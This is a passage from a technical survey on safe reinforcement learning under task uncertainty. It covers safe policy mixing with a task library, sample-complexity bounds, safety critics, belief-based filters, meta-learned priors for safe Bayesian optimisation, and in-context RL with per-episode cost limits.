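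$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.5 - \alpha \times 10 \ge 0,$$

which gives $\alpha \le 1/21$, or about 5%. The general formula is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{v_s - 2\varepsilon(L+2)}{v_s - 2\varepsilon(L+2) + 2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $L$ is the factor, introduced in the discussion of starting policies, that converts a difference between tasks into a possible loss of margin. It equals 190 at this discount.

The resulting policy is safe only on average over the random draw. In about one in 21 episodes, the agent runs a candidate that may be far over budget in the live task. The policy still meets Ni and Kamgarpour's definition of safe exploration, which treats the mixture as a single policy and limits its expected cost. It would not meet a limit on the cost of each episode.

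#### Later weights

Once the mixture has passed a check with the candidate at 5%, the agent has evidence about the candidate itself. A very dangerous candidate would have lowered the mixture's margin noticeably even at that weight. This lets the agent raise the weight by nearly half. With negligible simulation error, the rule is

$$\alpha_{m+1} = \frac{3\,\alpha_m}{2+\alpha_m}.$$

The weight goes from about 5% to 7%, 10% and 14%, passes one half at the ninth update and reaches 90% at the fourteenth.

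With simulation error included, the gap between the weight and its upper limit shrinks at a rate set by

$$C = \frac{2v_s + (4L+9)\,\varepsilon}{3v_s}.$$

The main text of the paper leaves out the factor $\varepsilon$, apparently by mistake. With $v_s = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, that version of $C$ would be 257, and the weight would shrink at the second update. The appendix includes the factor, and the step-by-step rule in the safety proof leads to the same expression. The correct $C$ is below 1, so the weight rises towards a limit of

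$$1 - \frac{(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}{v_s}.$$

The agent can therefore never rely entirely on the candidate. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ in this example, the limit is about 92%, so the agent would still run the safe policy in about one of every 13 episodes.

#### How long each check takes

Before each increase, the agent has to collect about

$$\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,v^2}$$

episodes, where $v$ is the predicted margin of the current mixture and $\delta$ controls the chance that the guarantee fails. For a run of 20 million episodes with $\delta = 0.001$ and a margin of 1, this is about 80,000 episodes of the safe policy before the candidate gets its first 5%.

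Later checks can take longer. If the candidate also has a margin of 1, reaching a weight of 90% takes about 1.1 million episodes in total. If the candidate instead uses its whole budget, as the best policies often do, the mixture's margin shrinks as the weight rises, and the total is about 10 million. No physical robot could run that many episodes. The formulas are more useful for showing what speeds up the process. For example, doubling the safe policy's margin cuts the first check to a quarter of its length.

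### How accurate the library has to be

The safety theorem requires

$$(8L+18)\,\varepsilon \le \xi.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the left side is $1{,}538\,\varepsilon$, so with a margin of 1 the error can be at most about 0.00065. For example, if a car skids on 5% of its hard stops, the library must contain a task in which it skids on between about 4.94% and 5.06% of them. At a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum error falls to about 1/159,000 of the margin.

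Even this tolerance is only enough for safety. If the error is the largest the theorem allows and the safe policy's predicted margin is exactly $\xi$, the candidate's weight can be at most one half, so the agent would run the safe policy in at least half its episodes forever. To raise the limit to 99%, the designer would have to reduce the error to about 1/77,000 of the margin.

If the tolerance condition holds, every policy the agent runs is feasible with probability at least

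$$1 - 26\,\delta - 9\,\delta\,\ln \mathcal{C}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D},\delta),$$

where $\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D},\delta)$ is the covering number of the task distribution $\mathcal{D}$. This is the smallest number of tasks such that a randomly drawn task is within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a covering number of 100 and $\delta = 0.001$, the guarantee holds with probability of at least about 93%. Part of the remaining risk is that the live task is an unusual one that the library does not cover. The training phase starts by sampling $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$ tasks, which is about 48 million here. Sampling that many may be practical when tasks differ by a single number, but not when each one requires a detailed physical simulation.

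With the same probability, regret over $K$ episodes is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\mathcal{C}K} + \frac{\varepsilon K}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is short for the covering number, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of searching the library, and its average per episode falls over time. The second comes from errors in the library and from cutting episodes short, and its average does not fall. A finer library reduces the second term but contains more tasks to search through.

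Ni and Kamgarpour also analyse a version that runs the candidates directly, as PCE does, and limits total violations without keeping every policy feasible. The first term of its regret bound is smaller by a factor of $1/(\xi(1-\gamma))$, which is 10 in the running example. This factor roughly indicates how much safe mixing increases regret, although the true difference could be smaller because both bounds are upper bounds.

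### Live data with and without a library

To compare methods, let $\kappa$ be the amount by which the final policy may fall short of the best feasible reward. Ni and Kamgarpour's method then needs about

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\xi\kappa(1-\gamma)^3}(\mathcal{D},\delta)}{\xi^2\,\kappa^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}$$

live samples. The subscript is the accuracy the library needs. It is 0.0001 when the margin is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and $\kappa$ is 0.1.

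Two methods without meta-training also keep every policy within budget with high probability. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced DOPE+, which learns a model of how the environment responds to each action. Where the agent has little data, DOPE+ assumes that costs are higher than they appear, so a policy that meets the budget under that assumption should also meet it in reality. It also assumes that rewards are higher than they appear, which encourages the agent to explore. As the agent gathers data, both adjustments shrink and it can use more of its budget.

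LB-SGD adds the logarithm of the safety margin to the reward objective, without learning a model of the environment. As the margin approaches zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes the policy back from the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved that this keeps every policy within the limit with high probability if the agent takes small enough steps and estimates its gradients accurately. Accurate estimates require more episodes near the limit, where halving the margin can multiply the number needed for each estimate by 16.

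| Method | Required before the first live run | Approximate number of live samples |
|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ | A safe policy and its expected cost | $S^2A \,/\, (\xi^2\kappa^2(1-\gamma)^6)$ |
| LB-SGD | A safe policy | $1 / (\kappa^6(1-\gamma)^{22})$ |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | A safe policy and a library | $\mathcal{C} \,/\, (\xi^2\kappa^2(1-\gamma)^5)$ |

The table omits constants and logarithms. The LB-SGD figure is for a single safety constraint and also omits some problem-dependent constants. Halving $\kappa$ multiplies the LB-SGD figure by 64 and the DOPE+ figure by 4. It also increases the covering number in the third row.

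A library helps most when the environment is large but only a few things about it are uncertain. With four actions, $S^2A$ is 9,604 for a grid of 49 cells and 400 million for a grid of 10,000 cells. If the only unknown is how often the agent slips, the covering number is the same for both grids.

#### A matching lower bound

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that for some task distributions, no algorithm can find a feasible, near-optimal policy with substantially fewer samples than theirs. They adapt a proof from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022), which shows that without meta-training the number of samples must grow in proportion to $SA/(\xi^2\kappa^2(1-\gamma)^5)$. Ni and Kamgarpour's bound replaces $SA$ with the covering number.

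The proof of the lower bound uses tasks in which the agent follows a branching path to one of many nearly identical places. In each task, one of these places has a slightly different transition probability, so the agent has to examine them all to find out which task it faces. The lower bound applies even to an algorithm that can start from any state and does not have to explore safely. In this worst case, therefore, exploring safely increases the number of samples needed by at most logarithmic factors.

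The example has about six states per task, so the covering number is roughly proportional to the number of states. A library would save little in this case compared with the best method that can sample any state but has no meta-training. The bound shows the method is close to optimal in the worst case, but other task distributions may allow faster learning. Ni and Kamgarpour cite earlier work without safety limits in which learning took fewer samples when tasks were easy to tell apart.

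Halving the margin at least quadruples both lower bounds on the number of samples needed to learn the task. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence when the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

### When the library stops helping

The number of tasks in the library can grow exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. Suppose each parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and two tasks are close if they differ by at most 0.01 in every parameter. Each stored task covers an interval of width 0.02 in each parameter, so one parameter requires 50 tasks, two require 2,500, and five require more than 300 million. In general, a uniform distribution over $d$ parameters requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ tasks for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, and Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the training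 phase then offers little benefit.

They expect more benefit from concentrated distributions such as a Gaussian. But their formula for a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions also grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, multiplied by $\sigma^d$. The library is small because the parameters vary little. When many parameters all vary widely, a Gaussian causes the same problem as a uniform distribution.

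If the covering number grows as $\kappa^{-d}$, the library method needs about $\kappa^{-(d+2)}$ samples. As $\kappa$ shrinks, this grows faster than the LB-SGD figure if there are more than four parameters. DOPE+ needs only about $\kappa^{-2}$, so in any environment with a finite number of states it has a better bound than the library method once $\kappa$ is small enough. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that, without safety limits, prior knowledge helps most when the agent is new to a task.

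A designer could make the library smaller by storing policies that work for many tasks. PCE already does this, and Ye and colleagues suggest it might allow a better bound. Ni and Kamgarpour select tasks rather than policies, so their library can contain many near-copies of the same policy.

### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method in the 7-by-7 grid mentioned earlier. The agent earns 10 at every step after it reaches the goal, and entering a hazard counts 10 against a safety budget of 1.5. The discount factor is 0.9. The noise in the agent's movements ranges from 0 to 0.5 across tasks and is near 0.3 in most of them. The best policy takes a short route between two columns that contain hazards when noise is low, and a longer route around the edge when noise is high.

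The library method was compared with DOPE+, LB-SGD and Xu and Zhu's constrained update on the ten test tasks. All four methods started from the same safe policy and stayed within budget. The library method had about 50% less regret than the best of the others.

The test suited a library well because the tasks differed in only one number and most were similar. Even so, a library would have to be large to meet the theorem's conditions. After the costs are rescaled so that each step costs at most 1, the budget is only 0.15, so the safe policy's margin can be at most 0.15. The theorem then allows an error of at most about 0.0001, and covering every noise level from 0 to 0.5 would take roughly 1,900 tasks. A candidate's initial weight would be at most about 0.7%.

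The experiment helps to separate two benefits of simulated training. The stored safe policy made the first attempts safe, and the library made later learning faster. DOPE+ and LB-SGD had no library, yet they were as safe as the method that did. All four methods depended on the safe starting policy, which came from simulation, and the analyses of DOPE+ and LB-SGD assume that the agent already has such a policy. Ni and Kamgarpour did not include a method that ran its candidates directly, so the results do not show how many violations the gradual mixing prevented.

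Faster learning does not necessarily reduce accidents, either. In a grid with little noise, the safe policy keeps to the edge, while the best policy takes the shortcut between the hazards. An agent that identifies its task sooner also starts taking the shortcut sooner, so it may enter more hazards while staying within its budget.

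## Judging danger when the agent does not know which environment it is in

The library method selects a policy to run for a whole episode. An agent can also use a safety filter, which checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces any that looks too dangerous. The same action in the same state can be safe in one task and unsafe in another, so the filter has to account for what the agent believes about its task.

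Suppose a car's model assigns a 10% probability to the road being icy. Driving fast is harmless on a dry road but ends in a crash on ice, so it is safe with 90% probability. The car can also brake gently at low speed, which carries no risk and shows whether the road is icy. A filter that requires at least a 95% probability of safety blocks fast driving but allows the braking test. If the tyres grip, the probability of ice falls to zero and the filter allows the car to speed up, but if they slip, the car stays slow.

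The test doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the tyres slip in 90% of test brakes on ice and in 5% on a dry road. If they grip, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of ice of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.012.$$

Driving fast is now 98.8% likely to be safe, so the filter allows it. If the tyres slip instead, the probability of ice rises to 67% and the filter still blocks fast driving.

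### Planning with a model trained on varied tasks

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to driving a rental car for the first time. An experienced driver starts slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car handles. The paper's method, CARL, trains several neural networks on data from many simulated environments to predict the result of each action. The data given to the networks does not identify which environment it came from, so their predictions have to cover a range of outcomes.

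In the new environment, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It proposes hundreds of short action sequences.
2. For each sequence $A$, the networks predict the reward $R(A)$ and the states the agent will pass through.
3. It picks the sequence with the highest score, $R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$. Here $g(A)$ adds up, over the steps of the sequence, the share of networks that give a catastrophe a probability above 0.5.
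4. It takes only the first action, adds the result to its data, trains the networks further and plans again.

Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so avoiding a predicted catastrophe outweighs almost any reward. They also tried a version that needs no examples of catastrophes and scores each sequence by the worse half of its predicted rewards. This version did less well, and in one running task it got about half as much reward as the main version.

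In one test, a simulated car had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. The training cars were 0.05 to 0.10 units wide, and the test cars were up to 0.20. At 0.20, the other methods hit the edge on nearly every attempt. CARL hit it much less often and was the only method to complete the turn, which it did by driving slowly and swinging wide. On familiar tasks, CARL's caution made it do slightly worse than a version that planned for reward alone.

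The results for balancing a pole on a cart were less encouraging. CARL trained on poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, CARL and nearly every other method failed on every attempt, though CARL kept the pole up for longer. A MAML baseline failed in almost every episode even on poles from the training range, despite having 1,500 times as many training episodes.

CARL can miss moderate risks because its penalty excludes any predicted chance of catastrophe below a threshold of 0.5. For example, at a spot where only the widest tenth of the training cars would touch the edge, a well-trained network predicts a 10% chance of catastrophe, which adds nothing to the penalty. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 did not help, because the car then often did not turn at all and sometimes hit other edges.

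CARL also scores each action sequence as if the agent would carry it out whatever happened, so it can't represent a plan such as "brake gently, then speed up only if the tyres grip". Braking gently would reveal how well the tyres grip, but the planner's scores don't include the value of that information.

### A safety critic trained on past accidents

Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, replaced the planner with a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the danger of an action. It estimates

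$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^t\, c_t\Big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the agent violates the safety constraint at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so this is the probability of a future violation, with later ones counting for less. MESA works in three phases:

1. **Meta-training.** The critic learns from recorded data from several environments, some of it unsafe, using the MAML objective with one gradient step per environment.
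2. **Adaptation.** The critic takes up to 500 gradient steps on a small set of recordings from the test environment. A recovery policy also learns to choose the actions that the critic rates safest.
3. **Live learning.** A task policy proposes each action. If the critic's estimate is above a threshold, usually 0.1, the recovery policy acts instead. Both policies and the critic continue to learn.

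The critic starts out pessimistic because it learned how dangerous each action was for agents that behaved randomly or were only partly trained. Its estimates become less pessimistic as it gets data from the more careful task policy.

The table shows the approximate size of the recordings, with the number of unsafe steps in brackets.

| Environment | Training datasets | Steps in each | Steps from the test environment |
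|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 (680) | 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 (1,200) | 200 (36) |
| Pole on a cart | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| Half-Cheetah with a disabled joint | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant with a disabled joint | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

Luo and colleagues report up to half as many violations during live learning as with earlier methods. This count excludes the violations in the last column, which happened in the same environment that the agent was about to enter. Those violations are not all separate accidents, because the recording continued after each one and a fallen robot can lie on its head for many steps. Still, someone has to collect this data before the safety critic can adapt.

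Luo and colleagues suggest using accident logs from earlier deployments. A robot would have relevant logs only if it had already crashed in its current condition, so one that had just lost power in a joint would have none. On Half-Cheetah, MESA worked nearly as well with a quarter of the test data, which would still contain about 600 unsafe steps, but its performance deteriorated with an eighth or less.

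The critic also heavily discounts distant violations. Its discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was usually 0.8, so a certain violation 11 steps ahead has an estimated risk of $0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the task policy can continue to act. A car may need to start braking more than 11 steps before a collision.

#### What meta-learning added

Simulated or recorded accidents could improve the critic without meta-learning. To separate the effect of the data from that of meta-learning, Luo and colleagues trained another critic on all the data pooled together, then adapted it to the same test data. This multi-task critic did almost as well as MESA in the navigation environments, perhaps because the safe routes hardly changed between versions. In the cart task, where the training poles were 0.4 to 0.8 long and the test pole was 1, MESA performed about as well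 as the other methods.

MESA had a clear advantage only with the two robots with legs, where the safe movements depend heavily on which joint has lost power. It also did better when Half-Cheetah's joints lost only part of their power, a kind of failure missing from its training data.

Even this advantage may not come entirely from meta-learning. MESA's critic adapted with a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0003 for the multi-task critic, so it may have adapted faster partly because it took larger steps. Meta-training prepared MESA's critic for a single gradient step, but the critic took 500 steps in these tests.

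Studies outside safety give further reason for doubt. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that multi-task training followed by fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-reinforcement learning when the test tasks were different jobs rather than variations of one. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023), multi-task training also had an advantage when simulated robots had to copy a behaviour from a few examples. Neither comparison measured accidents. Still, when a safety method that uses meta-learning beats an agent with no varied training, the improvement may come from the varied training and not from meta-learning.

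### Making belief part of the state

MESA's critic takes only the current state and the proposed action as input. On an unfamiliar road, it would have to assign fast driving the same risk before and after the agent brakes to test the road, unless its parameters were also updated. Li and colleagues avoid this by also giving the critic the agent's belief $b$, where $b(z)$ is the probability that the agent is in task $z$. They call the physical state $s$ and the belief $b$ together the information state.

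Their safety value is the probability that the agent never violates the constraint if it takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,b,a) = \mathbb{P}\big[\text{no violation at any step}\big].$$

The best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

$$Q_h^*(s,b,a) = g \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,b,a)\, V_h^*(s',b'), \qquad V_h^*(s,b) = \max_{a} Q_h^*(s,b,a).$$

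Here $g$ is 1 if the agent is safe now and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over everything the agent might observe next, which includes its reward, its new state $s'$ and whether it is still safe. For each observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$.

Actions that gather information can have a higher safety value under this equation because the agent chooses its next action after it has seen $o$. For the car choosing a side of the road, left and right are equally likely to be correct, so choosing at once has a safety value of 0.5. Waiting at the kerb to watch the traffic has a value of 1, because whatever the car observes leads to a state with a value of 1.

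Information helps the car on the possibly icy road in a different way. Driving slowly is safe on any surface, so the test brake would have a value of 1 even if it revealed nothing. The test is useful because it can raise the value of driving fast from 0.9 to 1, which lets the car earn more reward.

#### Why the method discounts danger

The Bellman equation has a practical flaw. In a state where the agent stays safe forever by standing still, it reduces to $V = V$. A value of 0.3 satisfies this as well as the correct value of 1, so a network trained on the equation could settle on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1:

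$$Q_h^*(s,b,a) = g\Big[(1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,b,a)\, V_h^*(s',b')\Big].$$

In the standing-still example this becomes $V = (1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h V$, whose only solution is $V = 1$. In general, each application of the equation multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_h$, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

The discounted value is the probability that the episode would end without a violation if it had a $1-\gamma_h$ chance of ending after each step. It approaches the original value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, but below 1 it can understate distant danger. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an action that leads to a certain crash 300 steps later has a value of about 0.951, so a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would allow it.

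#### From the theory to a working filter

Exact beliefs are usually too hard to compute, so the practical algorithm, ISDAC, uses PEARL's encoder, a network that infers a hidden task variable from experience. One policy learns to earn reward and another only to stay safe. If the critic's value for the reward-seeking policy's action is below $1-\delta$, a filter replaces that action with the safe policy's. A Lagrange multiplier is also used in training so that the reward-seeking policy learns to propose fewer actions that the filter would block.

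This filter can permit more risk than $\delta$ suggests. The critic assumes that the agent will follow the safe policy after the current action, but the reward-seeking policy can propose another action at the next step. Suppose it repeatedly proposes actions that each carry an independent 5% chance of a crash, and the agent is otherwise safe. Each action passes a filter with a 0.95 safety threshold, but the chance of surviving 20 of them is only 36%. The risk of ice does not build up like this, because an agent that has driven fast without skidding has learned that the road is dry. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) likewise distinguishes between being safe with a given probability at each moment and over a whole run, and designs its filter for the latter.

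ISDAC also departs from the theory by giving the critic one value drawn at random from the encoder's distribution, as a PEARL policy does, instead of the whole belief. If a car's encoder gives ice a 10% probability, the drawn value would be "dry" nine times out of ten, and the critic might then allow fast driving without a test brake first. Giving the critic the mean and spread of the distribution would follow the theory more closely.

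#### The Half-Cheetah tests

Li and colleagues compared ISDAC with two other methods on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot. One was ordinary PEARL. The other, PEARL-Lagrangian, adds a limit on expected cost. They trained each method three times on two sets of tasks:

- In one set, the robot earned reward for running fast, either forwards or backwards, with a speed limit of 6.0.
- In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3, with a speed limit of 1.5. There were 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different targets.

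PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian broke it less often, though still regularly. ISDAC almost never broke it and earned competitive rewards. ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL when the target speed was below the limit, and gave up reward to stay safe when the target was above it.

In these tests, the tasks in a set all have the same speed limit and differ only in what the robot earns reward for. An action that would take the robot over 1.5 is therefore unsafe whatever the target, and the true safety value does not depend on the belief $b$. A filter that ignored the belief could in principle have done just as well, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Their results are good evidence for a separate safety critic and a state-wise limit, but not evidence that tracking the agent's uncertainty about its task makes it safer.

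The published curves show how performance changed over meta-training, but not how many violations occurred in the robot's first moments on a new task compared with later ones.

### Hazards that depend on the hidden task

A better test needs tasks that differ in which actions are dangerous. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes one in which a simulated car meets a person crossing the road. The car is not told where the person is going, or whether they are on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move at about 2 metres a second and a Segway rider at about 8, so a gap that is safe with a pedestrian may be too small with a Segway rider.

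The belief-based filter watches how the person moves and updates its probabilities. It then guards only against movements that fit explanations it still considers likely. An ordinary filter guards against every possible movement throughout. In 1,000 trials against a simulated person who had learned to cause collisions, the results were:

| Filter | Trials without a safety failure | Trials in which the car completed its task |
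|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Physical state only | 77.7% | 37.6% |

So the belief-based filter was safer and much less restrictive, but it depended on the car's beliefs being right. In 475 of a further 20,000 trials, run with a slightly stricter filter, those beliefs wrongly ruled out the person's actual movement. The car had a safety failure in 338 of these (71%), compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (about 0.5%). The simulated person had learned to exploit this weakness by moving in ways that kept the car's beliefs uncertain.

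Hu's remedy is a classifier trained to predict, at the start of an encounter, whether the car's beliefs will be reliable. If it predicts they won't be, the car can hand control to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter. The classifier rejected just under 5% of encounters. In 20,000 trials that it accepted, failures fell from 438 to 107. The car's beliefs were again wrong in 101 of those 107 failures.

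The probability threshold for ruling out an explanation has to reflect how much harm could result if that explanation were true. Hu's filter ignores the possibility of a pedestrian or a Segway rider once its probability falls below 20%. With the same threshold, the car that gives ice a 10% probability would ignore ice and drive fast.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) study hidden physical properties such as friction and gravity. Their agent learns a set of basic motion patterns in advance. In a new environment, it finds the weighted combination of patterns that best fits the movements it has observed so far, then uses that combination to predict where each proposed action will lead.

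Before approving an action, the filter uses conformal prediction to add a safety margin based on the size of its recent prediction errors. This technique requires few assumptions about the environment. With 99 past errors and a 5% tolerance, for example, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the margin. Kwon and colleagues report fewer violations than with other methods in simulated tests, which included values of the hidden properties outside the training range. The margin is least reliable at the start, when the agent has few errors from the new environment.

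A filter can also treat uncertainty as a hazard. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to avoid both failures and situations in which the agent's model is very uncertain. As the agent collects data, the model improves and the filter allows more actions. On simulated pole-balancing and walking tasks, this reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with established methods. The method requires no list of possible tasks, but it could block experiments that are useful because their results are uncertain, such as a car testing its brakes.

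### Why overconfidence is dangerous

All these methods depend on the agent knowing how uncertain it is. Suppose a setting for a robot is safe if a measurement of its vibration stays below 0. The agent predicts a value of −1 and approves the setting only if the prediction plus two standard deviations is below 0. If the correct standard deviation is 0.8, the sum is 0.6 and the agent rejects the setting. If the agent wrongly believes the standard deviation is 0.4, the sum is −0.2 and the agent approves it. It then estimates the chance that the setting is unsafe at 0.6%, but the true chance is about 11%.

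Meta-training can make an agent overconfident in a new environment. An agent that has seen only a few tasks may assume that all tasks are alike and trust its first guess about a new one. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, describe existing meta-learning methods as often "grossly overconfident". Their alternative, F-PACOH, learns a Gaussian process from earlier tasks but penalises differences from a simple, standard one. Where earlier tasks provide little data, its predictions stay close to those of the standard process and its uncertainty stays high.

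*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses data from earlier tasks to decide how wide the standard process should be. Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a machine while trying only settings that its model predicts are safe. The model's caution depends mainly on two numbers: how much the measurements vary overall, and how far apart two settings can be before a result for one is little help in predicting the other. If the first number is too small or the second too large, the model is overconfident.

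Rothfuss and colleagues judge each pair of numbers by two standards. The model is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain at least 90% of new measurements, and likewise for other confidence levels. It is sharp if its intervals are narrow. Extremely wide intervals would always be calibrated, but the search would never find anything new that it could safely try. The method therefore looks for the sharpest model that is still calibrated:

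1. It takes the first few measurements from an earlier task, predicts the rest and checks how many fall inside the intervals.
2. It repeats this for every earlier task, for every possible number of initial measurements, and for 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%.
3. If a pair of numbers fails any check, it rules out that pair and all less cautious ones. If a pair passes every check, it rules out all more cautious ones, because their intervals would be needlessly wide.

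In one example, 20 evaluations were enough to find a nearly optimal pair. The full method, SaMBO, then uses F-PACOH to learn a more informative model from the same data and runs an existing safe search algorithm with that model.

One test used a real high-precision robot that moves along a straight track. The search had to choose three controller settings that minimised position error without causing damaging vibrations. The tasks differed in how far the robot had to move, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, which changed how it responded to the settings. SaMBO found good settings faster than the same search algorithms did without meta-learning, both on the robot and in simulation, and there were no safety violations.

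The search algorithms without meta-learning had no violations either. They used the same calibrated pair of numbers, so earlier tasks contributed to safety through calibration, while the meta-learned model mainly made the search faster. Unlike MESA, SaMBO learned from data without accidents, which in its experiments came from cautious searches that had stayed within the safety limit.

The method is narrower than the others because it chooses a few settings for each run, not an action at every step. Rothfuss and colleagues also warn that it may be unsafe if there is too little earlier data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones. They had 20 earlier tasks for the robot. Even if a model passed every check on 20 tasks chosen independently of it, it could be overconfident on up to 14% of new tasks, at the 95% confidence level. The true figure could be higher because the method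 used those same 20 tasks to choose the model.

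## Adapting from past attempts without retraining

A safety filter can block a dangerous action, but any update to the underlying policy's parameters can still make the policy worse. In-context reinforcement learning avoids these updates by keeping the parameters $\theta$ fixed after simulated training. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, H)$ adapts only through $H$, a growing record of past states, actions, rewards and costs.

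For example, a robot might drive into a box that its sensors cannot detect. The position and cost of the collision are added to $H$. The network was trained on many such records in simulation, and this training favoured steering around places where a cost had already appeared. The robot therefore takes another route on its next attempt, even though the network's parameters have not changed.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual explanation that the network's ordinary computation runs a learning algorithm on the record of past attempts. They argue that the network cannot simply have memorised good policies, because earlier agents of this kind adapted to tasks whose best choices were the opposite of those in training.

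Keeping the parameters fixed rules out the kind of instability that As and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned policies on real robots. It also lets a designer test whole deployments in advance by running the same network through thousands of simulated tasks from the first episode to the last. But the agent's behaviour still changes with every new entry in its record of past attempts. The agent can draw wrong inferences from that record, and the resulting unsafe actions can do as much damage as those caused by a bad parameter update. For example, a driving agent that has braked well on three dry stretches may speed up just before a patch of ice.

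### Imitating an algorithm

An early way to train such a network was algorithm distillation, introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). The designer runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saves each complete learning history, from clumsy first attempts to skilled later ones. A transformer then learns to predict the next action in these histories by minimising

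$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, H_t).$$

Because the histories show improvement, the network learns to improve. It can even learn from fewer attempts than the algorithm it imitates.

The method needs a great deal of data. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting enough histories can mean training thousands of separate agents. The network can also lose its ability to adapt from the record as training continues and come to rely on what is stored in its parameters.

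Moeini and colleagues built a safe version of AD, Safe AD, as a baseline. It trains on histories from a reinforcement learning algorithm that penalizes cost, and the network receives two extra inputs, the reward and the cost remaining in the episode. Nobody knows these values in deployment, so the user supplies targets instead. The user may ask for a combination of high reward and low cost that no policy can achieve.

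### A limit on every episode

The main method that Moeini and colleagues propose, SCARED, learns by acting in the simulated tasks instead of imitating recorded histories. Over a deployment of $K$ episodes, it seeks

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k,$$

where $G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the total reward and total cost of episode $k$, without discounting, and $\delta$ is the budget. The constraint covers the first episode as well as the later ones. MAML and Meta-CPO, by contrast, train only for performance after adaptation.

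A standard solver would give each episode its own price on cost. That would fix the number of episodes in advance, so SCARED uses a single multiplier $\lambda$ for all of them. Writing $g_k = \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta$ for the amount by which episode $k$ exceeds its budget, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max\{0, g_k\},$$

and the multiplier then changes according to the worst episode:

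$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\, \max_k g_k\}.$$

Suppose the budget is 10 per episode and three successive episodes have expected costs of 14, 9 and 6. A limit of 30 on the total would allow this policy, since the costs sum to 29. SCARED penalises the 4 units by which the first episode exceeds its budget, without subtracting the unused budget from the other two, and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by $4\eta$. $\lambda$ falls only when every episode is under budget.

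#### What the theorem covers

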